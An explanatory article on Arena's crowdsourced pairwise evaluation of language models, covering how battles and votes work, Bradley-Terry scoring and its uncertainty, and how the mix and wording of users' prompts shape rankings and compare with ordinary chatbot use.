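# Crowdsourced pairwise evaluation of language models on users' own prompts, and the treatment of prompt wording

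## What is an arena comparison, and what counts as the prompt?

An arena is a website where people compare the answers of two language models without knowing which models wrote them. A language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text in reply to text. The visitor types a request (the prompt), reads two answers side by side and votes for the better one. The site then ranks the models using many such votes. The largest of these sites is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

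Most tests of language models use a set of questions that is written once and given to every model. On Arena, users write their own prompts, so each vote depends on one user's wording. Two users who want the same thing seldom ask for it in the same way, and it is not obvious whether a good test should remove these differences or keep them.

### A battle from start to finish

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, an Arena help page from November 2026, describes the steps. The user picks the chat option and types into a box labelled "Ask anything...". Two models answer side by side, with their names hidden. A user who can't decide yet can write follow-ups, which the same two models answer until the user votes and the names appear.

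A user can prefer the left answer, prefer the right one, call it a tie or declare both bad. These are the only four outcomes in the roughly 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released to researchers. A tie may reflect an easy prompt rather than equal ability. If someone asks for the capital of France, two models of very different ability will both get it right. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) makes this point about ties in general, treating a draw as a sign of an easy question more than of two equal models.

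To keep the comparison blind, Arena counts a vote towards the ranking only if the user cast it before the models' names appeared, according to its *FAQ*. Models sometimes reveal their identity in their answers, so *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform founders' paper on their method, describes a keyword filter that drops any conversation containing a name like "GPT" or "Anthropic". The site also has a Side by Side mode, in which users choose two models by name, and a Direct mode, in which they talk to one. Side by Side votes never count towards the leaderboard, and Direct mode ordinarily has no voting.

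That last rule now has an exception. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of Direct sessions into battles partway through the conversation, and it has counted those votes since 12 May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These users came to get something done, not to compare models, and their prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding. Users can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote counted this way picks a winner.

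### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena began collecting votes on 24 April 2023. A little over a week later, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) announced the site in a blog post, *Chatbot Arena*, and ranked nine models using 4,700 votes. The team belonged to LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, and its own model, Vicuna, ranked first. The ranking did not yet include ChatGPT or GPT-4. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models.

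In September 2024, LMSYS moved Chatbot Arena to its own website to give the project more independence (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The team announced in spring 2025 that it would become a company. On 28 January 2026, it changed its name from LMArena to Arena, explaining that it had "outgrown the 'LM'", since the platform had expanded well beyond text.

In June 2026 Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the whole platform, including images and video, had more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, with over 10 million visitors a month. Arena's page of 22 November 2026 showed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for the Text leaderboard, the descendant of the original Chatbot Arena. Across the platform, there are more than eight conversations for every vote. Part of that gap comes from Direct mode, and part from voting being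 voluntary and unpaid. LMArena tells users there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure. The votes therefore come from a small, self-selected part of what people type.

### Fixed questions and fresh ones

Chiang and colleagues classify their method and other benchmarks (standard tests for models) by two features. The first is whether the questions come from a fixed set or the test keeps collecting new ones. The second is whether answers are graded against a known right answer, called ground truth, or by which answer people prefer.

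| | Static: a fixed set of questions | Live: fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground truth** | MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM-8K | Codeforces weekly contests |
| **Human preference** | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena |

The top left cell holds exam-style tests such as GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Codeforces, a programming competition, regularly publishes new problems, but a program can still check the solutions. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval give every model the same fixed list of open-ended requests and mostly use another language model in place of a human judge, which is why Chiang and colleagues label that row "(approximated) human preference".

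They grant that exam-style tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but object that such tests leave out open-ended requests, that the questions leak into the data developers use to train later models, and that for many complex tasks nobody can write down a single right answer. The last problem is also why people vote on the answers, since no program can mark a wedding speech, for example.

Arena sites ask for a comparison rather than a mark out of ten because, according to Chiang and colleagues, a site with a large and shifting crowd can't get everyone to apply the same grading scale. One person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine. Choosing between two answers is quick and needs no agreed scale. But a comparison alone doesn't show how good either answer is, since one of two poor answers can still win; the "both are bad" button recovers some of that information. Comparisons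 also suit a field in which new models appear every week. Zheng and colleagues wanted a system that could rank a new model after relatively few trials, without comparing every pair of models. The Bradley-Terry statistical model now does this by turning wins and losses into one score per language model.

Chiang and colleagues give three reasons for letting users enter any prompt they like. They argue that this brings in more varied requests, motivates people to take part by giving them free help with something they want, and yields prompts that represent real use. The first two reasons seem plausible. The third is an empirical claim, and Chiang and colleagues themselves expected the users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, which would skew the prompts. LMArena later added a fourth reason, that a developer can't train a model to memorise a test that changes all the time.

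An arena can crowdsource blind votes between two answers without relying on voters' own prompts. TTS Arena, for example, where people compare synthetic voices, lets visitors type their own sentence for the voices to read, but its ranking counts only votes on sentences from the site's own random supply. Arena itself has also moved slightly away from relying on users' own wording. Its home page in November 2026 offered starting points such as "Create a landing page" and "Make a game", so some prompts presumably now begin from Arena's phrasing.

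Arena's methods of judging models have changed more than its source of prompts. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked models on longer, multi-step jobs by signals such as whether users download the resulting files or ask for another try. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists two additions from July: a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy, and one judged by reward models, which are programs that Arena bases on its users' past votes. The 2024 description still holds for the main Text leaderboard.

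### One request, three wordings

"The prompt" sounds like a single thing. In practice the text that a model answers has several layers, and different people write them.

The task is what the user wants done. Travel planning will serve as an example, since it is among the topics that Chiang and colleagues found when they sorted Arena's prompts by subject. Say a parent wants a plan for three cheap days in Lisbon with a six-year-old. The wording is the particular way the parent puts this. Here are three:

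- **Terse:** "lisbon 3 days me + 6yo, cheap. plan?"
- **Conversational:** "Hi! My six-year-old and I will be in Lisbon for three days and we don't have much money. Could you plan the trip for us?"
- **Structured:** "Act as an experienced travel planner. Write a three-day itinerary for Lisbon. Travellers: one adult, one child aged six. Budget: low."

All three prompts ask for a plan and give the same place, length of stay, travellers and budget. They differ in spelling, politeness and layout, and the structured one assigns the model a role. Two prompts reasonably count as differing only in wording if the same parent would be equally happy with the same answer to either.

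The line between rewording a prompt and changing its content is blurry in places. Adding "as a table, one row per hour" changes the task, because the parent is now asking for something else. Leaving out the child removes a fact. People who write tersely often do leave out facts, so in real data the effects of short wording and missing information are hard to separate. A model might also answer the terse version with a short list and the structured version with two pages. This could be a failure of consistency, or it could be reasonable, since someone who writes only eight words may want a short answer.

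The third layer is the earlier conversation. It hardly mattered in the data up to January 2024, because the average battle had 1.3 turns. The redesigned site of May 2025 made it matter more by letting users continue the same chat after voting. According to LMArena, the site then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer from the previous round as if it were their own earlier reply. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model gets the previous answer from its own side of the screen. If the parent now types "less walking on day two", two new models have to revise a plan they didn't write, and after a tie each revises a different plan.

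About 70% of the votes in that release were the first in their session, so this doesn't affect most of the data, but the later votes are enough to change scores. When LMArena compared rankings from first votes only with rankings from all votes, every model in Google's Gemini family did worse with the later votes included, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. The two Gemini models that LMArena examined more closely did better when the inherited answer came from another Gemini model. Arena found a related pattern in the converted Direct sessions of 2026, where models had an advantage if the earlier turns came from the same company, and it added a term to its scoring formula to remove that advantage.

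The last item is the system prompt, a set of instructions that a model receives before anything the user types and that the user usually doesn't see. It might ask for brief answers or a friendly tone. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy page for its leaderboards, states that "The model provider may choose a system prompt", so the two models in the Lisbon battle may have different instructions.

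### Who decides what

The user chooses the task and the wording, writes any follow-ups and decides when to vote. Each model's developer sets the system prompt. Arena decides the rest, including which models are paired and how an old conversation carries over to a new pair. Under its April 2026 policy, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and new or leading models may appear more often than others.

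Arena also decides which prompts and votes count after collecting them. In September 2025 it began removing picture requests that users had typed into the text arena by mistake, and votes from people whose voting pattern looked arbitrary. In February 2026 it added a filter against "noisy or underspecified prompts" to its text-to-image ranking, which comes close to judging prompts by their wording. The filter might well exclude a picture request written like the terse Lisbon note, although plenty of people write that way.

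So Arena already intervenes in some layers, by correcting for the company behind an earlier answer and screening out some prompts, but it leaves the wording of a text prompt to the user. Suppose the parent sends the terse version and the left-hand model wins. The wording made no difference to the vote if the structured version would have improved both answers equally. But if the structured version would have greatly improved the right-hand model's answer and done little for the left, the vote depended partly on the parent's eight hurried words.

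One response is to treat wording as a nuisance variable. The tester either holds it fixed, as a static benchmark does when it words every question the same way, or varies it on purpose and averages the results. The opposite view is that tidying the prompts would remove part of what the test ought to measure, because people really do write "6yo, cheap. plan?", and a model that handles such prompts badly is a worse model for them. A third view is that wording is incidental and its effects average out over millions of votes. That would require each model to meet much the same mix of wordings, and the score would still be an average over the way Arena's users write, which may differ from how other people write.

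## How do votes on thousands of different prompts become one score?

Arena ranks models using the Bradley-Terry model, which allows for the strength of the opposition. Ranking them by the share of battles they win would favor models that mostly meet weak rivals, and no two models on Arena meet quite the same rivals. Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017) notes that Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess tournaments in 1929.

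### From win rates to points

The formula gives each model a strength, which is a positive number, and assumes that two models share the wins between them in proportion to their strengths:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A has strength 7 and B has strength 3, A wins seven battles in ten. Only the ratio matters, so doubling every strength doesn't change the predictions. The ratio, 7 to 3, is the odds that A beats B. Odds multiply along a chain, so if B also beats C at 7 to 3, A should beat C at 49 to 9, or 84% of the time.

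Differences are easier to read than ratios, so Arena takes logarithms. A model's score is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, plus a constant. With d standing for A's score minus B's, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% when the scores are equal. A 70% win rate means odds of 7/3. The base-10 logarithm of 7/3 is 0.368, and multiplying that by 400 gives a gap of about 147 points. In the chain above, A is about 147 points ahead of B and 294 ahead of C.

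| Score gap | Predicted win rate of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 34 | 55% |
| 147 | 70% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The 400 and the constant, originally 1,000, put the scores in the same range as chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the conversion "purely cosmetic". A score of 1,527 means nothing by itself because only the gaps between scores predict anything.

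Those gaps are small among the top models. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520, so Carbon should win 51% of their battles. The fifteenth model was 34 points behind the first and should win about 45% of battles against it.

Since December 2023 the site has counted a tie as half a win for each side, so a 51% "win rate" includes half of the ties. Counting ties this way narrows the gaps between models' scores. In November 2026, the top model led the fourth by 19 points on Arena's main leaderboard and by 24 points on a version that leaves ties out.

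### Finding the scores

Arena estimates the models' scores from the votes using a method called maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives a probability for each vote that people cast. Multiplying these probabilities together shows how well the scores fit the data, and the computer searches for the scores that make the product as large as possible. This calculation is a logistic regression.

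Suppose three models play 100 battles per pair. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C 80 times, a little less than the 84 predicted by multiplying the odds from the first two results. No set of scores matches all three results. The best fit puts A 131 points above B and B 131 above C, which predicts 68, 68 and 82 wins. Each prediction is slightly off, but the predicted total of 150 wins for A is exactly right, as are the totals for B and C. The best fit always reproduces each model's total number of wins, though not necessarily its record against each opponent.

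The fit can also compare models that were never paired in a battle. The 427 models on the Text leaderboard make 90,951 possible pairs, and many of those pairs have had no battles. Alpaca 13B, a model from 2023, has almost certainly never been paired with Gemini 4 Carbon. The gap between their scores comes from a long chain of battles that connects them through other models.

Chatbot Arena first used a different method, the Elo system from chess. After every game, the winner gains K × (1 − its predicted chance of winning) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where K is a chosen constant. If K is 32, the winner of an even match gains 16 points. Because ratings are updated after each game, recent games count for more than old ones, which makes sense for a chess player who is improving.

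LMSYS gave two reasons for replacing Elo with Bradley-Terry scores in December 2023. Most language models stay the same after release, so there is no reason for recent battles to count for more than older ones. The site also has the complete history of battles, so it can fit all the scores at once. Elo ratings had been unstable, so the team had been shuffling the battles into 1,000 random orders and averaging the resulting ratings. The Bradley-Terry scores were almost the same as those averages, with better estimates of their uncertainty.

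The change had a drawback. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a score updated after each vote never settles but adapts when conditions change, whereas a score fitted to the whole history does not adapt. The choice of ranking method can also affect the results, as researchers found when they tested four methods on the same votes, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025).

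### When some pairs meet more often than others

Arena pairs some models much more often than others. Data that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024 include 3,053 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, but only 106 between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Some of this imbalance is deliberate, because a battle between two closely matched models resolves more uncertainty than one with a predictable winner. In a simulation based on real votes, Chiang and colleagues chose each pair according to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval. They needed 4,400 votes to estimate the pairwise win rates to a given precision, compared with 6,800 when they picked pairs at random. The reduction was small for the scores themselves, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

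If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, uneven pairing would not change the scores in the long run. When the formula is only roughly right, the pairs with the most battles have the most influence on the scores. If A and C in the three-model example met 10,000 times instead of 100 and A still won 80% of the time, A's lead over C would drop from 263 points to 241, even though no win rate had changed.

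The remedy is to weight each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pair comes up. Each battle between A and C then counts for a hundredth as much as before, the three pairs have equal influence, and the lead goes back to 263. Arena introduced an improved version of this reweighting in July 2025 and warned in its changelog that the scores would become less certain, with more ties in the ranking. The uncertainty grows because a few battles between a rare pair carry a lot of weight.

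Arena's policy claims that, because of reweighting, "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased." This fairly describes how the method handles pairs of models, provided that every pair has some chance of being compared, since a pair that is never compared has no votes to reweight.

### How sure is a score?

A model that meets an equally good opponent 1,000 times should win half of the battles, but luck will push the result up or down. The typical size of that deviation, called the standard error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points. Close to 50%, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points of score, so the standard error of the score is about 11 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice that far on each side, or about ±22 points.

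That is wide for the leaderboard, where 22 points separated first place from fifth in November 2026. Arena's policy requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, but most models have far more. The leader then had a score of 1,526±10 from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up had 1,522±5 from 20,779. The simple calculation above gives the same margins for those numbers of votes. It also shows that halving the margin takes four times as many votes.

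With hundreds of models and unequal weights, the real calculation is harder. The textbook formula for the uncertainty of a maximum-likelihood fit assumes that the model behind it is correct, and nobody expects Bradley-Terry to be exactly correct. Chiang and colleagues therefore use what statisticians call a sandwich estimate:

V = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

Here V is the uncertainty of the scores, H describes how quickly the fit gets worse as the scores move away from their best values, and G describes how much the individual votes scatter around the predictions. The expression is called a sandwich because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the formula for predicting votes is right and every vote has equal weight, G equals H and the sandwich reduces to the textbook expression. Otherwise, it still gives valid intervals in large samples.

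The main alternative is the bootstrap, which refits the scores on many random resamples of the votes. When Chiang and colleagues replayed 213,576 votes, the two methods gave nearly identical intervals, though the sandwich intervals were slightly narrower in large samples. The live site still used the bootstrap until July 2025, when Arena switched to a direct formula that needs much less computing.

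Arena also uses these intervals when it ranks models. Since November 2025, it has shown both a raw rank, which is the model's place when models are ordered by score, and a rank spread, which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In the November 2026 table, a Moonshot model in 24th place had only 3,995 votes and a spread of 9 to 50, while the OpenAI model just above it had 43,925 votes and a spread of 13 to 34.

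The overlap rule is cautious. The leader's interval ran from 1,516 to 1,536, and the interval for Meta's third-placed model ran from 1,505 to 1,517. These overlap by one point, so the spread for Meta's model includes first place. But the 15-point difference would probably be significant in a direct test, if the errors in the two scores are roughly independent.

All of these intervals estimate how much the score would move if Arena collected a fresh batch of votes in the same way. They don't account for changes in what people ask.

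### Where the prompt drops out

The Bradley-Terry formula contains the two models' scores but nothing about the prompt. In December 2025 LMArena published Arena-Rank, the program that calculates its leaderboards, with an example that builds a ranking from the 140,000 released conversations. The example loads only three columns, which give the first model, the second model and the winner. It doesn't use the prompts, although they are in the same dataset. Arena's default text ranking adds terms for the style of the answers and a few known biases, but it still pools votes on difficult code with votes on birthday poems.

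A's win rate over B is therefore an average over whatever prompts the two happened to meet on. Suppose that A is the better programmer and B the better conversationalist. A wins 60% of battles on coding prompts and 45% on casual ones. If 20% of the prompts are about coding, A's overall win rate is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48%

and A comes out about 14 points behind B. If half of the prompts are about coding, the same sum gives 52.5%, and A is about 17 points ahead.

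| Share of coding prompts | A's win rate against B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | −35 |
| 20% | 48% | −14 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 52.5% | +17 |
| 100% | 60% | +70 |

The order flips when coding passes a third of the prompts, even though neither model has changed. Raising coding's share from 20% to 50% shifts the gap between their scores by 31 points, roughly the distance between first place and eleventh or twelfth in November 2026. More votes wouldn't help, because a million votes would measure the 48% or the 52.5% win rate very precisely, and both would be correct for their own mix of prompts.

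The numbers here are invented, but differences between topics can be much larger. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. These rates correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 points on the Arena scale. Thirty prompts per topic is very few, and the judge was an AI rather than a crowd of users, but chance can hardly explain a difference that big. GPT-4 led on every topic they listed, so a different mix of these topics would have changed the size of its lead but not the ranking. A different mix could change the ranking when two models are close overall and good at different things.

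Reweighting doesn't fix this, because it corrects for which models were compared but not for which prompts they were compared on. Suppose A leaves the arena after a spring in which 20% of prompts were about coding. In the autumn the share is 50%, and A's developer enters the same model under a new name. If both entries are compared only with B, and equally often, the first will score 14 points below B and the second 17 above, so the leaderboard will show a 31-point gap between two entries for the same model.

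In 2023, LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4 and found that the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. The March version had left the arena when the June one arrived, so a shift in users and their prompts could explain the gap. LMSYS listed this possibility along with two others: the March version had never faced the newer models, or people really did prefer it. The team brought the March version back and collected 1,000 new votes, and it still did well against other models. That makes a shift in prompts less likely as the main cause, though 1,000 votes are too few to rule out a smaller effect.

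The mix of prompts keeps changing, partly because of Arena's own decisions. Arena noted that counting votes from converted Direct sessions would shift the distribution of prompts and could move some scores slightly. Since July 2025 it has also kept only a limited number of copies of the most frequent prompts, the top 0.5%, which removes about 10% of all votes. This limit is sensible, because thousands of people typing the same riddle would otherwise have a large influence on the ranking, but it is also a choice about what the average should cover.

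The same arithmetic applies to terse and structured prompts as to casual and coding ones. If rewriting a terse prompt as a structured one helps one model more than the other, a score depends on how many users write each way.

### When the assumptions fail

Bradley-Terry assumes that each model has a single strength. The coding example breaks this assumption because A is stronger than B at one thing and weaker at another. Bradley-Terry also requires battles that connect all the models to one another, and it assumes that preferences are transitive, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.

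Connection is the easiest to check. If two groups of models never meet, the votes contain no information about the gap between them. One-sided results also cause trouble. A new model that wins its first 20 battles has no finite best score, because a higher score always fits a perfect record slightly better. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the exact condition, which goes back to Ford in 1957: however the models are divided into two groups, some model in the second group must have beaten some model in the first. A large arena will usually meet this condition after enough votes. Smaller ones can add a penalty for extreme scores, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do in their extended version of the model.

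Transitivity can fail because of the prompt mix alone. Suppose three kinds of prompt are equally common, and the better model of any two wins 60% of the time. From best to worst, the models rank A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on casual chat, and C, A, B on translation. Each kind of prompt has a consistent ranking, but A is better than B on two of the three kinds, as is B than C and C than A. Overall, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 53% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

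Real arena data contain circles too. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found one in Arena's votes on prompts with images: Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. They report that such circles are common, although every dataset they examined had one model that beat all the others. Some circles will be accidents, because random votes between models of similar strength often produce them even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right, as *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* points out.

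Scores are still useful when the Bradley-Terry assumptions fail. Maximum likelihood then finds the closest transitive approximation to the real pattern of wins, according to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026). Predictions for particular pairs may be wrong, but the fit still reproduces each model's total wins. If every pair of models has been compared and all pairs have equal weight, a model with a higher score always has a higher predicted total. The scores then rank models by their average win rate against all the others, known as the Borda count, which doesn't depend on Bradley-Terry being true.

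On Arena that reading is only approximate, because many pairs of models have never been compared. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that with missing pairs the two rankings can differ even when the formula is correct. The average also depends on which other models are on the list. If preferences are not transitive, adding a dozen models that A beats easily can move A above B without any new battles between A and B.

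Chiang and colleagues also describe a score that doesn't assume transitivity, so it can be used even when model A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. It averages the log-odds of winning over every possible chain of battles that leads to a model, and it equals the Bradley-Terry score whenever the Bradley-Terry formula holds. Like the Bradley-Terry score, it depends on the prompt mix, because it is calculated from one overall win rate for each pair of models.

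## How varied are arena prompts, and do they resemble ordinary use?

An arena score is an average over the prompts people typed, so its meaning depends on those prompts. Arena's founders believed that letting people choose their own prompts would bring in many kinds of request, and that these would represent real use. These are separate claims, because a varied set of prompts can still include some kinds of request more or less often than ordinary use does.

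Arena's prompts are varied. It is harder to tell whether each kind of prompt is as common there as in ordinary use, because ordinary use differs so much between products.

### Six hundred topics

In early 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested how varied Arena's prompts were by sorting them into topics. They used an OpenAI model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They then compressed each list to five numbers, because clustering works badly with very long lists, and searched for dense groups of at least 32 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo named each group based on ten of its prompts.

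The prompts fell into 600 clusters. The largest, on word play and phonetics, held only 1% of the prompts. Other large clusters covered poetry, cooking, emails and letters, sports, pet care and vehicle fleet management.

The 1% figure shows that no narrow kind of request dominated, but a broader subject might have. The 600 clusters included separate ones for web development, SQL databases, basic Python, games in Python and multi-threading in C++. Each held less than 1% of the prompts, but all of them are programming, and a coarser sorting might have made programming the largest topic by a wide margin.

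Chiang and colleagues also checked whether prompts on each topic distinguished a strong model from a weak one, using the previous section's comparison of GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B. Both models are long out of date. Between the two extremes, Python games and film recommendations, GPT-4's win rate was 86.7% on C++ multi-threading and 73.3% on SQL, but only 65% on basic Python, slightly below its 66.7% on poetry. So the difficulty of a request probably matters at least as much as its subject. Challenging prompts that the team picked from across the clusters separated the leading commercial models from the open ones more clearly than MT-Bench did.

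### What people asked in 2025

The 140,000 battles that LMArena released in July 2025 show how the mix of prompts has changed. In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. LMArena reported that by mid-2025 English had fallen to slightly more than half, with over 100 languages in the data. Arena's own classifier labeled about a third of the prompts "hard". Hard prompts and coding had become considerably more common, while mathematics and creative writing had declined. For its figures on the redesigned site, LMArena counted only the first vote in each session, a sensible precaution given that one session had 118 votes.

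Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the same release independently in *Who Defines "Best"?*. They had a language model write a short English description of each prompt's topic, grouped these into 400 clusters, and then arranged the clusters, partly by hand, under 53 categories and eight main headings. The prompts are varied, with categories that include travel, law, religion, chemistry and home maintenance. But about 30% of them concerned programming and AI, a concentration that can be hard to see in a list of 600 small clusters.

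Jung and colleagues added the descriptions so that prompts would group by what users wanted rather than by shared words. The three Lisbon prompts from the first section would probably get much the same description and be placed in the same cluster. This kind of analysis measures the variety of tasks and, by design, ignores differences in wording.

There is less evidence about wording. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a catalogue entry for the same data, notes that prompts almost never recur across different pairs of models, but this doesn't show whether the tasks are new or only the wording is. Jung and colleagues found one task, counting the r's in "strawberry", 205 times with small differences in wording.

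### Enthusiasts and testers

Chiang and colleagues expected the site to draw hobbyists and researchers, who would have come to try the latest models, more than 50 of which it offered for free. By January 2024 the average user had cast fewer than three votes, so the votes didn't simply come from a few devotees, although some users may have voted far more often than the average.

The main fields in the 2025 release describe the conversation and the vote, but not the voter's age or job, so readers have to guess from the prompts who uses Arena. Jung and colleagues take the 30% as a sign that software developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the sample is also skewed by who chooses to vote.

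Some visitors come to test the models. The strawberry question became popular because language models used to get it wrong, and few people who type it need the answer. Jung and colleagues also found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Users picked a winner in 79% of the battles with these prompts, even though the two replies often barely differed. Jung and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, and most of them probably are.

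The greetings counted make up a little under 1% of the votes, and the strawberry question about 0.15%, so the obvious tests are too rare to distort the scores much. Less obvious tests are impossible to count, because someone who enters a logic puzzle with a known answer looks the same in the data as someone who is stuck on it. Test prompts have an advantage over ordinary ones, because a voter who already knows the answer can tell which model got it right.

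If Arena's users are mostly enthusiasts, their prompts may differ from those of ordinary users. Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (2026) compared people who had signed up for its Claude models at least six months earlier with newer users. Requests from the most experienced users included AI research, managing code repositories and revising manuscripts, while haikus, sports scores and food for a party were typical of newcomers.

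The experienced users' conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude itself. They brought different tasks, which explained some of the gap, but about 3 points remained within the same narrowly defined task, and 4 points after Anthropic also controlled for model, type of use and country. Experienced users may have learned to write better prompts, or people who adopt a technology early and still use it six months later may be unusual to begin with. If Arena's crowd resembles the experienced group, the models there get better-worded prompts than most people would give them.

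### Which ordinary use?

ChatGPT has more than a billion users, which makes it a natural comparison for ordinary use. In June 2025, midway through the period that LMArena's release covers, 29% of ChatGPT messages asked for practical guidance, 24% sought information and 24% concerned writing. The share of Arena prompts about computer programming was about seven times the 4.2% that the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports for ChatGPT that month.

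Part of that difference comes from the counting methods. The ChatGPT figure is a share of messages, whereas Jung and colleagues counted votes. Their 30% includes topics such as choosing between AI models and managing servers, which a narrow programming category could miss. They also sorted by subject, while "practical guidance" and "writing" describe what the user is trying to do, so a request to improve a programmer's cover letter could fit many of the categories.

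In *Signals individual data* (2026), OpenAI says that its figures for individual ChatGPT use leave out business accounts and its coding tool, Codex, and so probably understate business and technical use. Accounting for all of this would narrow the gap with Arena, but probably not close it.

Arena looks much more ordinary when compared with Claude. In February 2026, 35% of conversations on Claude.ai involved tasks from computing and mathematical jobs, as Anthropic defined them using a US database of occupations, so by that standard Arena's users don't ask about programming unusually often.

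Anthropic's June 2026 report sorted conversations by what the user took away from them. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, roughly half of the 35% in the earlier report. Some of this drop may be real, since coding had been moving from the website to Anthropic's other products and the new figure also covers Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. But the choice of category probably explains much of it. A question about why a program keeps crashing counts as computing when sorted by task, but as an explanation when sorted by what the user took away.

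| Source | Period | What counts as coding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena: Chiang and colleagues | up to 2024 | votes in Arena's coding category | 19% |
| Arena: Jung and colleagues | April–July 2025 | votes on programming and AI topics | about 30% |
| ChatGPT: United Nations University | June 2025 | messages about programming | 4.2% |
| Claude.ai: Anthropic | February 2026 | conversations on tasks from computing and mathematical jobs | 35% |
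| Claude chat and Cowork: Anthropic | spring 2026 | conversations that mainly produce code or technical work | about 17% |

These differences are large enough to matter for scores. In the previous section's invented example, model A is better at coding and model B at casual conversation. A would be about 3 points behind B if 30% of prompts were about coding, but 30 points behind if the share were 4.2%, as it is for ChatGPT.

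Arena prompts look closer to ordinary use in their languages. In *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English. Slightly less than half of Arena's prompts in 2025 were in a language other than English. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of prompts from a year earlier. The most common other languages may also differ. On ChatGPT they are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, whereas Chinese was second to English on Arena in 2024.

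Ordinary use is also changing. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in the period to June 2025, while searches for information rose from 14% to 24%. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because some students were on holiday. The mix also varies over the week, with personal conversations rising from about 35% of Claude use on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images, audio and video accounted for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages by the second quarter of 2026. Arena ranks models on images and video separately, so its Text leaderboard is not meant to match that part of ordinary use.

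### Same topics, different prompts

Even if an arena matched ordinary use in every category, its prompts might still differ from those people write elsewhere. AI companies keep most of their logs private, so researchers have studied this possibility with open collections of prompts.

The best-known collection of ordinary chatbot conversations is WildChat. People got free use of ChatGPT through the website Hugging Face and agreed to share their conversations. The first release contained a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), and a later one contained 4.8 million. Because nobody came to WildChat to compare models, it is a natural baseline for judging whether arena prompts resemble ordinary use.

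WildChat is an imperfect sample of ordinary use because it contains large families of nearly identical prompts from automated programs, such as bots that request images or label data. To limit these, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) kept at most five prompts that began with the same 100 characters. WildChat's prompts are also, on average, about ten times as long as those in *Search Arena* (2025), a set of comparisons between models that can search the web. This may be partly because of the bots and partly because search questions tend to be short.

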